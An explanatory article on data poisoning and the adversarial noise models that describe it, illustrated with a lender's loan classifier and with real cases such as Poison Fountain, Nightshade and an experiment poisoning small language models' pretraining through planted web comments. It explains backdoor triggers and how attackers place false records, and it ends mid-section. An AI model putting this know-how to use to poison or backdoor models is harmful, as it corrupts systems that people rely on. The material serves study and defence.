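# Data poisoning attacks and the adversarial noise models that describe them

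## Data poisoning and the learning model used to study it

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine learning system through its training data. A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples instead of hand-written rules, so anyone who can change the examples can change the behaviour. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of such attacks from the US standards institute NIST, defines data poisoning as an adversary controlling part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. This definition leaves out removing data, which *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) also counts as poisoning. The wider definition suits the theory better, because one of the theory's two main models lets the attacker remove data.

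Vassilev and colleagues trace the first known data poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed misleading network traffic to a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Two years later, Nelson and colleagues attacked spam filters by writing spam that contained many words common in legitimate mail. A filter trained on those messages blocked so much legitimate mail that it was hardly worth using.

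Poisoning happens before or during training and affects the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Evasion attacks and prompt injection target a finished model and leave its parameters unchanged. An evasion attack alters an input, for instance by changing an image slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. Prompt injection is possible because a large language model receives both instructions and data as text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document that the model will process during a task. The same web page could poison a model if a developer collects it for a training set, or act as a prompt injection if a deployed assistant opens it while answering a question. Taking the page down stops the prompt injection but doesn't undo the poisoning of a model that has already trained on it.

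### A lender with 10,000 records

A lender might hold 10,000 records of past loans. Each record contains what the lender knew about the applicant, such as income, existing debts and years in the current job, and a label, "repaid" or "defaulted". The lender uses these records to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, and then uses the classifier to predict whether a new applicant will repay.

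Attackers might have different goals for this classifier. A competitor might want it to be inaccurate in general, so that the lender turns away customers who would repay and lends to ones who won't. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning because it can make a whole system unusable. An applicant who expects a refusal might want only their own application misclassified, which is targeted poisoning. A fraud ring might prefer a backdoor, which makes the classifier predict repayment when an application contains an agreed detail, the trigger, such as an odd spelling of an employer's name. The classifier behaves normally on other applications. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than the other two attacks because the ring must get the trigger into both the training records and the later applications.

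The lender has a fair chance of noticing the competitor's attack, because it would lower the classifier's overall accuracy. The other two attacks are much harder to notice, because overall accuracy barely changes if the classifier is wrong about one applicant out of thousands, or about a handful who share a strange spelling.

How the attacker gains access to the records also matters. The records may come from many contributors, such as several hundred brokers, a few of whom send in false ones. Or they may all come from one source, such as a credit bureau, which withholds or alters some of them to spoil the result. In an interview for Columbia University's *Voices of CS*, the computer scientist Yizhi Huang matched the first case with malicious noise, a model in which the attacker controls a randomly selected set of examples, and the second with nasty noise, in which the attacker chooses the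 examples.

### Probably approximately correct learning

To determine how much damage corrupted data can do, one first needs a precise account of what training achieves with good data. Leslie Valiant proposed the standard account, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984.

The PAC model starts from a distribution D over inputs. For the lender, D is the population of people who apply for loans, with some kinds of applicant more common than others, and the lender does not need to know what it looks like. There is also a target function f, equally unknown, which gives the right label for every input and belongs to some known class C of functions. The learner (the training algorithm) receives n examples of the form (x, f(x)), where each x is an independent draw from D. These are the clean examples. The learner returns a hypothesis h, its estimate of f, and the error of h is the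 probability that h mislabels a fresh draw:

error(h) = Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)], with x drawn from D.

An algorithm PAC-learns the class C if, for every f in C and every D, given a large enough sample, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis with error at most ε. Here ε is the accuracy parameter and δ is the confidence parameter.

ε and δ are easy to confuse. Angluin and Laird (1988) distinguish them in *Learning From Noisy Examples* with the example of a customs official who has to learn to recognise smugglers on sight. The official will accept a rule that is right 80% of the time, so ε is 0.2. But the rule would be worthless if the training period happened to include an unusual run of travellers. The official wants to be 98% sure that this has not happened, so δ is 0.02.

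In Valiant's version, the algorithm must succeed for every D, which theorists call distribution-independent learning. In fixed-distribution learning, it has to succeed only for one D, known in advance. This difference completely changes some of the results about poisoning.

Training and test examples come from the same distribution D. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, point out that this makes the PAC criterion reasonable, because an input too rare to appear in training will rarely appear later, so a hypothesis that gets it wrong barely raises its error rate. This suits a lender worried about general accuracy, but it is the definition's main weakness for one worried about targeted poisoning, since a hypothesis can meet the PAC criterion and still be wrong about one chosen applicant.

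The model is also an idealisation, as Huang says. Most real data are not independent draws from one fixed distribution. In a recession, for example, many borrowers default on their loans together. Also, no function of a loan application form determines exactly who will repay.

### Fitting a cut-off

The simplest useful version of the loan problem has one input, a credit score from 0 to 1,000 in whole points. Suppose that applicants who score 620 or more repay and the rest default. The lender knows that some cut-off separates the two groups but not that it is 620, so C contains 1,001 rules, one for each possible cut-off.

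The natural way to choose a cut-off is to try each one, count the records it gets wrong, and keep the one with the fewest errors. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). With clean data, at least one cut-off makes no errors, and several may. If the highest-scoring defaulter on file has 617 points and the lowest-scoring repayer has 621, then every cut-off from 618 to 621 classifies all the records correctly, and ERM may return any of them. The error of the chosen cut-off is the share of future applicants whose scores fall between it and the true cut-off.

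Angluin and Laird set out a short argument for why ERM works here. Take a rule with error above ε. The chance that it agrees with one random example is below 1 − ε, and the chance that it agrees with m of them is below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class has N rules, the chance that any bad one survives all m examples is below N·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ gives a sufficient sample size:

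m = (1/ε) · ln(N/δ).

For the 1,001 cut-offs, with ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.01, the formula requires 116 records, and the lender has many more than that. Because the required number grows with the logarithm of N, a class a thousand times larger would need only about 70 more records.

The argument fails when the class is infinite, as it is if scores can take any value on a line. The number of examples needed then depends on how flexible the rules are, which is usually measured by the VC dimension d, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. A cut-off can label any single score either way, depending on whether it is just below or just above the score. With two scores, say 550 and 700, no cut-off can label the 550 "repays" and the 700 "defaults", so the cut-offs have d = 1. Rules of the form "repays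 if the score lies between a and b" have d = 2, because they can label two scores in all four ways but cannot label the outer two of three scores "repays" and the middle one "defaults". Rules that add up 20 weighted details about an applicant and compare the total with a cut-off have d = 21. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to d, and a class is PAC-learnable from a finite number of examples exactly when d is finite.

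None of this accounts for computing time. For a cut-off, ERM only requires sorting the records and counting errors. For richer classes the search can be infeasible, and Angluin and Laird show that minimising disagreements is intractable in general. Theorists therefore ask separately whether the data contain enough information to find a good hypothesis and whether an algorithm can find it efficiently, meaning in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

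### Random noise and adversarial noise

A single false record can leave the lender with no cut-off that fits every record. ERM still returns the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest records, but whether that cut-off is good depends on how the false record got into the file.

In the kindest case the errors are accidents. Angluin and Laird defined random classification noise, in which each label independently has the same probability η, below one half, of coming out wrong, while the inputs stay as they were. Perhaps a clerk mistypes one outcome in five, so η is 0.2. The true cut-off will then disagree with about 2,000 of the lender's 10,000 records. Now take a cut-off that is wrong about 10% of applicants. On the 9,000 records where it is right, it disagrees with the 1,800 that the clerk mistyped. On the 1,000 where it is wrong, it disagrees with the 800 that the clerk entered correctly.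 That makes 2,600 disagreements against 2,000, and chance moves either figure by only about 40. In general a hypothesis h disagrees with a noisy example with probability

η + (1 − 2η) · error(h),

so the true function always has the lowest expected count, and noise merely narrows its lead over the others. More data can make up for a narrow lead. Angluin and Laird's argument shows that

m = 2 / (ε²(1 − 2η)²) · ln(2N/δ)

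examples suffice. With ε and δ as before, the lender needs about 6,800 records at a noise rate of 20%, 61,000 at 40%, and 6.1 million at 49%. The bill rises steeply, but there is always a bill that the lender could in principle pay. Only at one half do the labels carry no information at all. Efficient algorithms can often manage it too. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, gave a general way of adapting many of them to this kind of noise.

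An attacker, unlike the clerk, can put all the errors in the same place. In adversarial models, the noise rate η is the expected share of the training examples that the attacker controls; at η = 0.1, that is about 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 records. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,000 genuine records have scores between 620 and 659, all marked "repaid". The attacker supplies 1,000 false records with the same scores, all marked "defaulted". A cut-off of 620 now disagrees with the 1,000 false records and a cut-off of 660 disagrees with the 1,000 genuine ones, so ERM could return either. If it returns 660, the lender will wrongly refuse more than a tenth of all applicants.

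Collecting more data does not break the tie. With 100,000 records and the attacker's share unchanged, the band holds 10,000 genuine records and 10,000 false ones. A cleverer method than ERM would not help either, because the same file could equally have arisen if the true cut-off were 660 and the "repaid" records in the band were the fakes. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the noise rate as essentially a lower bound on the error that any learning algorithm can achieve in these models.

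The attacker in these models is powerful. In Kearns and Li's version, he has unlimited computing power and knows the target function, the distribution and the internal state of the learning algorithm. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that real attackers seldom know this much. A guarantee proved against the theoretical attacker therefore also holds against weaker ones who control the same share of the data in the same way. However, a given broker or bureau may be unable to do the harm that the theoretical attacker can.

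### How the theory came to describe poisoning

Valiant studied learning from corrupted examples in 1985, a year after he introduced the PAC model. He gave each example a fixed, independent chance of coming from an adversary, showed that a modified version of one of his own algorithms could withstand a low rate of such errors, and suggested that high rates might defeat any algorithm. Kearns and Li, whose full paper appeared in 1993, confirmed this for a wide range of classes. They motivated their worst case mainly with faulty teachers and unreliable transmission equipment rather than sabotage, since failing hardware can corrupt data in unpredictable ways. In 2002 Nader Bshouty, Nadav Eiron and Eyal Kushilevitz introduced nasty noise, in which the adversary sees the whole sample before deciding what to corrupt. Security researchers had been building poisoning attacks on working systems since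 2006 when, in 2017, Mahloujifar and colleagues connected these attacks to the theory. They observed that a proof that learning is impossible under adversarial noise can be read as an attack in which someone injects malicious training examples. Blanc and colleagues cite several papers from 2018 onwards that treat the noise models and data poisoning as closely related.

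## Malicious noise and data from many contributors

Malicious noise, the model Valiant introduced in 1985, describes an attacker who can put bad examples into a data set but cannot choose which good examples the learner keeps.

### One coin for each example

Blanc and colleagues define a model in which the learner receives n examples one at a time. Each example starts with a random draw of an input x from the distribution D, followed by the toss of a coin that comes up heads with probability η. On tails, the learner receives the clean example (x, f(x)). On heads, the attacker may replace it with any input and any label. When choosing the replacement, the attacker knows all earlier examples but not the later draws or tosses.

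For the lender's file at η = 0.1, the attacker rarely gets fewer than 940 or more than 1,060 records from the coin flips. He can invent an applicant who scored 659 and defaulted and enter that applicant 500 times, but he can't pick out and remove the genuine applicants who scored 640 and repaid.

Each false record replaces a genuine one, but the coin toss doesn't depend on what the genuine record contains, so every range of scores loses about a tenth of its records. If 1,111 of the original 10,000 records had scores between 620 and 659, about 111 of them disappear. The learner would receive exactly the same kind of file if all the coins were tossed first and genuine applicants were drawn only for the tails, and then nobody would have removed any records. The lender would hold about 9,000 independent draws from D, untouched by the attacker, and about 1,000 records that the attacker added.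 This is why Blanc and colleagues class malicious noise as additive.

### Huber's contamination model

Statisticians had a model of added bad data two decades before Valiant's. In the contamination model that Peter Huber published in 1964, the learner's examples are independent draws from a mixture

D̂ = (1 − η)D + ηE,

where E is any distribution the attacker likes. Huber's attacker is oblivious, because he has to commit to E before anyone draws a sample. An adaptive attacker looks at the clean sample first and then adds to it. If the sample has n examples, he may add n·η/(1 − η) of his own. For 9,000 clean loan records and η at 0.1 that comes to 1,000, a tenth of the final file.

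The malicious attacker knows more than Huber's and less than the adaptive one, because he sees past examples but not future ones. Blanc, Lange and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* that Huber's model, malicious noise and adaptive addition are nevertheless equivalent, in the sense that an algorithm that copes with Huber's oblivious attacker can be turned into one that copes with the adaptive attacker, using polynomially more data and computing time.

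The words "turned into" are needed because a particular algorithm may cope with an oblivious attacker but not an adaptive one. For example, a program might read a long list of fair coin tosses and answer "yes" only if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An oblivious attacker who mixes in some biased tosses leaves the chance of a "yes" near 1%. An adaptive attacker counts the heads, adds at most 99 more, and gets a "yes" every time.

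The learner can fix this by asking for a much larger sample than it needs, letting the attacker corrupt it, and running the original algorithm on a random subsample. The attacker cannot know which examples will be chosen, so his count no longer helps. The larger sample has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible inputs, and Blanc and colleagues show that some growth of this kind is unavoidable. They also mention a less artificial case, in which a standard method for picking out the relevant variables succeeds against an oblivious attacker but often fails against an adaptive one. Their theorem implies that subsampling would make the method work against the adaptive attacker too.

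### Strong malicious noise

Blanc and colleagues also define a strong variant of malicious noise, in which the whole clean sample exists before the attack begins. A coin toss for each example then determines whether the attacker may replace it. The attacker chooses all the replacements at once, knowing the complete data set and which examples can be replaced.

The loan file gives a rough idea of how much this foresight helps the attacker. Suppose the genuine records are spread evenly around the true cut-off of 620, 25 at each score, and the attacker wants ERM to return the highest possible cut-off. His best plan is to enter all his false defaulters at one score above 620. This works if they outnumber the genuine repayers from 620 up to that score. A strong attacker counts both groups and picks the highest score that works, which will usually move the cut-off to near 660.

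An ordinary malicious attacker has to choose the score while most of the records are still to come. The difference between the two counts typically deviates from its expected value by about 45 records, so to be nearly certain of success he has to aim about four points lower, for a cut-off of 656. With a million records, he would have to aim less than half a point lower to be equally certain. Foresight therefore helps the attacker in this example, but it helps less as the file grows.

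### Honest and dishonest brokers

Huang's example of malicious noise is data from several sources, some reliable and some deliberately corrupt. In the Columbia University interview, he says the difficulty is that the learner can't distinguish the clean data from the corrupt data. The clean data are still representative and would be enough to learn from if the learner could pick them out.

Poisoned examples can also be hard to detect in practice. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined data that many people contribute for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing language model on a smaller set of examples. It tested three programs that detect anomalous text and a language model that judged the quality of each example. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

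The lender's version might have 400 brokers, each of whom sends 25 records. Forty of the brokers, or 10%, are dishonest. They send 1,000 false records between them, the other 360 send 9,000 genuine ones, and once the lender has shuffled the 10,000 together the file looks just like one that the coins could have produced. (A lender who keeps a note of which broker sent what can do better, but malicious noise gives the learner no such note.)

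The noise rate, however, is a share of records, not of brokers. If each honest broker sends 25 records and each dishonest one sends 50, then the 10% of brokers who are dishonest supply 18% of the file.

It also matters which brokers are dishonest. If they are scattered at random, the lender loses a random subset of the genuine records. But if most of them work in one city, the lender may get hardly any genuine records from that city, and the genuine records that remain no longer represent the people who apply for loans. The malicious noise model rules this out, so a lender who relies on it is assuming that a broker's dishonesty is unrelated to the kind of customers the broker serves.

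Brokers also send records in batches. Suppose that each broker independently has a 10% chance of being dishonest. With 400 brokers, the number of false records would typically differ from the expected 1,000 by about 150, compared with 30 if each record independently had a 10% chance of being false. The larger variation is probably tolerable. With ten brokers who send 1,000 records each, the average is still 10%, but the share in a particular file can be far from it. There is a 35% chance that no broker is dishonest and a 7% chance that at least three are, in which case the attackers control at least 30% of the records.

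Batches can also make the genuine data less informative, because records from the same honest broker may be correlated. Twenty-five genuine records from one broker may all concern people who worked at the same factory, and if it closes they may all default together. In the extreme case, where each honest broker's records are near copies of one another, 9,000 genuine records provide little more information than 360 independent ones. This correlation is a bigger concern than coordination among the dishonest brokers, because the attacker in the model already coordinates all his false records perfectly.

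### Poison Fountain

The open web is a much larger collection of contributors, and some of them are openly trying to poison the training data collected from it. Futurism reported in January 2026 on Poison Fountain, a project that aims to damage AI models by feeding harmful training data to crawlers, the programs technology companies use to collect web pages. According to a single source cited by The Register, the project's members work for major US AI companies.

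Poison Fountain's content comes from one web service run by the project's developer, which generates new text or code on every request. Owners of other websites can set up their servers to forward crawlers' requests to this service, so that a crawler requesting a page from one of those sites receives the service's output.

The most detailed measurements come from Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*. They collected 2,000 responses from the service in August 2026, and three team members checked 322 by hand. Sixty-eight percent of those contained at least one defect, such as a false fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. One piece of code had the two branches of a condition swapped, and an otherwise ordinary sports report described a game played by the Fort Worth Astros, a baseball team that does not exist. The annotators found no defect in the rest, so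 even a data set made up entirely of Poison Fountain pages would not be entirely false.

Zhang and colleagues then searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used to build training sets. In the six monthly crawls from January to June 2026, they found 14 pages from the Poison Fountain feed, all from the feed developer's own address. They tested one independent website that passes requests on to the feed, and it did not appear in the archive.

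Pages from a related tool, Nepenthes, got further. Nepenthes is a crawler tarpit, which generates an endless maze of linked nonsense pages to waste a crawler's time. The same researchers found 511 captures of one Nepenthes maze in those crawls, and a Nepenthes page from early 2025 had ended up in FineWeb, a published data set for training language models.

So there is good evidence that output from these tools reaches the places where developers look for data, and in one instance it reached a finished training set. This is not evidence that a model has changed. Fourteen pages in a public archive, perhaps a third of them harmless, do not settle whether one has, particularly since companies also run their own crawlers.

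### Nightshade and the Pravda network

Nightshade, released in January 2024, is a tool that makes small changes to an artist's images before the artist posts them online. A person would hardly notice the changes, but they are meant to mislead image generators, so the contributors of the misleading data are the artists themselves. Zhang and colleagues report that people downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release.

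In this case, there is experimental evidence of a changed model. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the research behind the tool, fewer than 100 poisoned images can corrupt what the image generator Stable Diffusion XL produces for a given prompt. They also cite later work in which such protective alterations became weaker when the people training the model adapted to them or enlarged the images first. The download figure shows that many people wanted the tool, but not whether their images have altered a commercial image generator.

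Nightshade fits the malicious noise model less closely than it first appears to. An artist who posts only the altered version of a painting also withholds the clean one. If such artists were a random sample of everyone who posts images, clean examples would be lost evenly, as they are when coin flips decide which examples are corrupted. But the sample is presumably not random, since some kinds of artist have more reason than others to object to image generators. If nearly everyone who paints in a certain style uses the tool, clean examples of that style become scarce, and this scarcity damages the data in addition to the altered images.

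The Pravda network is a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government, an article from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to reproduce Russian disinformation, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab later found that popular chatbots cite the network's sites. The network's operators add whole pages under many addresses, so it fits Huang's description of a data set with some deliberately corrupt sources fairly well. However, the citations don't establish that the network has poisoned any model in the strict sense.

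### Live search can look like poisoning

A false page can mislead a chatbot that searches the web before it answers, even if the page was not used in training. A chatbot that cites a Pravda site most likely found it in such a search rather than in its training data.

Timing often shows that a chatbot found a claim through live search rather than learning it in training. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who spent 20 minutes making a web page that ranked the best hot-dog eaters among technology journalists, with himself in first place. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating the ranking. A day is far too short for a company to collect the page, train a model on it and release the result, so despite the title, the chatbots seem to have found the page through live search.

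The same goes for a hoax from r/PoisonAI, a Reddit forum whose members post absurd stories for AI systems to pick up. In June 2026, the search engine DuckDuckGo's assistant presented one of these stories, about the death of the US president, as fact. According to Exame's *Ele criou um fórum no Reddit para sabotar o negócio bilionário* (2026), the assistant had drawn on Reddit posts, a fake local news site and some unrelated material. Teddy Ferdinand, a security specialist quoted by Exame, says that the model may have been working correctly and that someone had manipulated the information given to it.

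A false claim that a chatbot repeats with its web search switched off would be better evidence of poisoning. Ideally, an otherwise similar model trained without the planted pages would not repeat it. This comparison is hard to make from outside the company that trained the chatbot, but researchers can make it with small models they train themselves.

### From planted comments to a trained model

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who uses automated software to leave comments on other people's websites. They estimated how many of these comments would end up in the data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. A comment gets that far only if the page accepts comments, the software that extracts the page's text keeps the comment, and the page passes the developer's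 filters.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced these comments with planted ones in their own copies of the pages. About 72% of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5% of the pages that still carried one then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.13%, the share of all crawled pages from which a planted comment would reach the training data. A planted comment already on a page has about a 4% chance of reaching it.

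Whole-page deduplication, which removes repeated documents, made no difference. This is unsurprising, since the same comment posted under two news articles still leaves two different pages. Advertisements were useless to the attacker because the crawler stores the page before the advertisement loads.

The 0.13% figure may be too high, because some sites will block automated comments in ways that a stored page doesn't show. Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, to avoid harming anyone, so they could not test for these defences. The figure also depends on one public set of filters, and a company's own filters might be stricter or laxer.

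For the second half, they trained language models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The poison consisted of short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement that favoured the attacker's preferred company than to the same statement with the names swapped. The largest model did so 52.5% of the time without poison, 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training text, and 71.5% when it made up 0.1%.

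The researchers then gave the models a round of clean fine-tuning, of the sort that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and this removed most of the effect. The largest model's preference fell to within about three percentage points of the unpoisoned one's. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect at the highest dose, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Public assistants have been through similar fine-tuning, so the results for the raw models probably overstate what users would notice. One also can't multiply the two halves together to predict the effect of a real campaign, because the first is measured in pages and the second in the amount of text.

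### Noise rates after crawling and filtering

Malicious noise has no filters in it. The attacker's examples arrive at rate η and the learner trains on all of them. To apply the model to web data, one has to use the rate after selection. If a share a of the clean examples survives selection and a share b of the poisoned ones, then a rate of η becomes

η′ = ηb / (ηb + (1 − η)a).

Only the ratio of b to a matters. Graf and colleagues found that 7.2% of pages with natural comments passed the filters, compared with 5.5% of pages with planted ones. Selection at those rates would lower a 10% noise rate to 7.8%. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public set of code filters, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Those rates would lower a 10% noise rate only to 9.9%. The first filtering process discards most pages and the second discards little code,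 but neither does much to separate poisoned data from clean data.

Selection also changes the clean data. Filters that favour long, well-formatted English pages leave a sample that no longer resembles the web. The malicious noise model can account for this if D is the distribution of pages after filtering, but then its guarantees only cover inputs that resemble those pages, and the questions people ask a chatbot may not.

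The real attackers are weaker than the model's in one respect. The malicious attacker in the model sees every earlier example before he writes the next one, but Poison Fountain's developer cannot see what a company's crawler has already collected. He released 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026, and each took effect immediately on every site that uses the feed. Between releases, the feed is close to Huber's fixed distribution E. The websites that use the feed should not be counted as independent contributors, because they all carry data from a single source.

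The developer's ignorance does little to help the learner, given the equivalence that Blanc and colleagues proved in 2022. The size of η matters more, and for commercial language models nobody outside the companies can measure it. Zhang and colleagues point out that operators of commercial crawlers don't publish what they fetch or store.

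## Nasty noise and a source that withholds or alters data

The malicious noise model assumes that the learner loses clean examples at random. That assumption is doubtful if the dishonest brokers all work in one city, and it makes no sense for a lender that gets its whole file from one credit bureau. A bureau can read every record before it sends any, and nasty noise describes an attacker in that position.

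### The attacker sees the sample first

Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (1999), in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*, defined the model in a conference paper, and the journal version followed in 2002. The learner's data come about in four steps:

1. The learner asks for n examples. Independent draws from D, each with its correct label, make up a clean sample of that size.
2. The attacker reads the whole clean sample. He also knows the target function, the distribution and the learning algorithm.
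3. A draw from the binomial distribution with parameters n and η fixes how many examples he may corrupt. This is the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability η.
4. He picks that many examples, whichever he likes, and replaces each one with any input and any label.

At η = 0.1, the bureau and the malicious attacker can each corrupt about 1,000 of the lender's 10,000 records, but the bureau chooses which ones.

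Blanc and colleagues point out that, in step 3, the number of corruptions only has to follow the binomial distribution on average over all possible samples. The attacker can therefore save his larger allowances for the samples where they would do the most harm. This gains him little, because the allowance for the lender's file typically varies by only about 30 records. Blanc and colleagues also define a version in which the attacker corrupts exactly ⌊ηn⌋ of the n examples. They show that this reduces the number of corruptions by at most √n + 1 on average, which approaches zero as a share of the file as n grows.

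### Removing and adding

Each replacement removes a clean example and inserts a false one. Blanc and colleagues therefore describe nasty noise as an attacker who first removes about ηn examples and then adds about ηn of his own, whereas the attacker in malicious noise can only add examples.

The split is easiest to write down for an oblivious attacker, who changes the distribution before anyone draws a sample. Let D stand for the distribution of correctly labelled examples. The attacker divides it into a part K that he keeps and a part R that he removes,

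D = (1 − η)K + ηR,

and then puts a distribution E of his own in the place of R, so that the learner draws from

D̂ = (1 − η)K + ηE.

Huber's attacker can only add examples, which produces (1 − η)D + ηE. The other formula has K in place of D. The attacker chooses K and can leave out of it every example of any kind that makes up no more than a share η of D.

Theorists measure the change from D to D̂ by the total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Here it is at most η. For example, if a tenth of real applicants are seasonal workers and the file contains none, the distance is at least 0.1.

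The nasty attacker is adaptive, so he is at least as strong as the oblivious attacker in these formulas. In 2022, Guy Blanc and colleagues conjectured that subsampling, their defense against adaptive attackers who add data, also works against other kinds of corruption. Blanc and Gregory Valiant (not the Leslie Valiant of the PAC model) have since proved this for attackers who replace data.

### Changing only the labels

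Sometimes an attacker can't change the inputs. The lender might take incomes and debts from its own application forms and rely on the bureau only to report who repaid. A dishonest bureau could then mark a repaid loan as a default, but it couldn't add or remove applicants. This restricted form of nasty noise is label-only noise, which Bshouty and colleagues called nasty classification noise.

Label-only noise is closely related to agnostic learning, a version of PAC learning that drops the assumption that some rule in the class C labels every example correctly. The learner only has to do about as well as the best rule in C, whose error theorists call opt. According to Blanc and colleagues, many papers describe the agnostic setting as one in which a rule in C labelled the data and an adversary then changed a share opt of the labels. This is strictly a different model, because that adversary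 has seen the sample, while the agnostic adversary is oblivious.

Their 2022 paper shows that the two are equivalent for statistical query algorithms, which use the data only to estimate averages, such as the share of examples that a rule gets wrong. A proof that one of these algorithms tolerates agnostic noise therefore also holds when a bureau falsifies outcomes after reading the file.

### One source for the whole file

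The credit bureau matches the example of nasty noise Huang gives in the Columbia University interview. He says such a source can leave the clean data unrepresentative, so even a learner who could identify every clean example might still have a misleading sample.

Nasty noise allows any pattern of data loss, as long as the total stays within the attacker's limit. It therefore covers the multi-source cases that malicious noise excludes, such as when dishonest brokers are concentrated in one city or when nearly every painter in an art style posts altered images.

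A lender can't rely on training a model on part of the file and testing it on the rest, because the bureau has read and altered the whole file, and the test records may have the same gaps as the training records. A standard technique in learning theory has a similar weakness. To make success more likely, a learner splits a large sample into pieces, trains a hypothesis on each, and uses one last piece to pick the best. With nasty noise the pieces are no longer independent, because the attacker saw the whole sample before deciding what to corrupt. Blanc and colleagues construct a case in which this technique fails, and they needed a much more delicate method to replace it.

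### Withholding alone

Suppose the bureau withholds records but invents none. This is subtractive contamination, and in the oblivious version the learner draws from K.

Every record that remains has its correct label. The learner therefore has a clean sample, only from K instead of D. A distribution-independent algorithm works for every distribution, K included, so given enough records it returns a hypothesis with error at most ε on K. Its error on R could be anything up to 1, since it has seen nothing from R. D consists of K and R in the proportions 1 − η and η, so

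error on D = (1 − η) · (error on K) + η · (error on R) ≤ (1 − η)ε + η.

With ε at 0.02 and η at 0.1, the hypothesis is wrong about at most 11.8% of applicants. Blanc and colleagues use the same step in their proof that efficient algorithms for malicious noise can be converted to handle nasty noise in distribution-independent learning.

A real bureau would look at the records before choosing which to withhold, so the remaining ones would not be independent draws from any fixed K. For ERM, simple counting still gives almost the same answer. A cut-off that fits all 9,000 remaining records can be wrong only about the 1,000 withheld ones, which are 10% of the original file. That file was an honest sample of 10,000 records, so with 99% probability, all 1,001 cut-offs have error rates on it within about 2.5 percentage points of their true error. The lender's cut-off is therefore wrong about at most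 roughly 12.5% of applicants.

Withholding has a weakness that adding doesn't, because it can only remove evidence against other rules. The true rule still fits every record in the file. If 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants scored between 620 and 659 and the bureau withholds all of them, the file contains defaulters up to 619 and repayers from 660, and every cut-off from 620 to 660 fits it. The lender would have received the same kind of file if the true cut-off were 660 and the bureau had withheld defaulters in that range. A lender who picks 640 is wrong about roughly half the people in the gap, or 5% of all applicants, whether the true cut-off is 620 or 660. A lender who picks either end might be wrong about nobody or about 10% of all applicants.

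### A group that disappears from the file

The bound of (1 − η)ε + η applies to the average error over all applicants. It does not limit the error for any one group, and an attacker who withholds records can choose which group the errors affect.

Suppose that seasonal workers make up 10% of applicants. They all score below 620 because their incomes are irregular, but they repay their loans. Everyone else repays if they score 620 or more and defaults otherwise. The lender considers rules with a cut-off and, optionally, an exemption for seasonal workers. The true rule is a cut-off of 620 with the exemption.

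The bureau withholds the records of all 1,000 seasonal workers. A cut-off of 620 fits the other 9,000 records perfectly with or without the exemption, so a lender who prefers simple rules will leave the exemption out. The classifier then refuses every seasonal worker who applies, although all of them would have repaid. Its error is 0% for everyone else, 100% for seasonal workers and 10% overall.

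If the lender had lost 1,000 records at random, the file would still have contained about 900 records of seasonal workers, each contradicting the rule that lacks the exemption. In this simplified example, one such record would have been enough to rule out that rule, so the bureau has to leave none in the file.

The bureau can do the same damage by altering about half as many records as it would have to withhold. If it marks 501 of the 1,000 seasonal workers as defaulters, the true rule disagrees with 501 records and the rule without the exemption disagrees with only 499, so ERM selects the wrong rule. Each altered record both removes evidence for the true rule and adds evidence against it. This double effect also underlies Bshouty and colleagues' result that no algorithm can guarantee an error below 2η under nasty noise. The bureau changed only labels, so protecting the inputs would not have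 saved the seasonal workers.

Protecting the inputs does help the lender when the bureau withholds records. If the lender's own application forms show that a tenth of its customers are seasonal workers and the bureau's file has none, the lender can easily see that something is wrong. The learner in the PAC model can't make this comparison, because its only information about D comes from the sample.

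Small groups are also easy to remove. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, the bureau has to remove only 100 records, and the lender's overall error rises by at most about one percentage point. The lender would probably not notice, even though the classifier could be wrong about everyone in the group.

### When removal makes learning impossible

Withholding a share η of the data therefore adds at most about η to a classifier's error, but this doesn't hold for every kind of learning. In distribution learning, the examples have no labels, and the learner estimates the distribution they come from. For example, a lender might want to know what mix of people applies for loans. The learner knows that the true distribution p belongs to some class, and its error is the total variation distance between its estimate and p. The class is learnable if, for any ε and δ, some finite number of examples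 is enough whatever p is.

Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, asked whether a learnable class stays learnable after an attack. They required that, with enough data, the error fall to a constant multiple of the noise rate η, where the constant is the same for every η. Requiring the error to go to zero would be too demanding.

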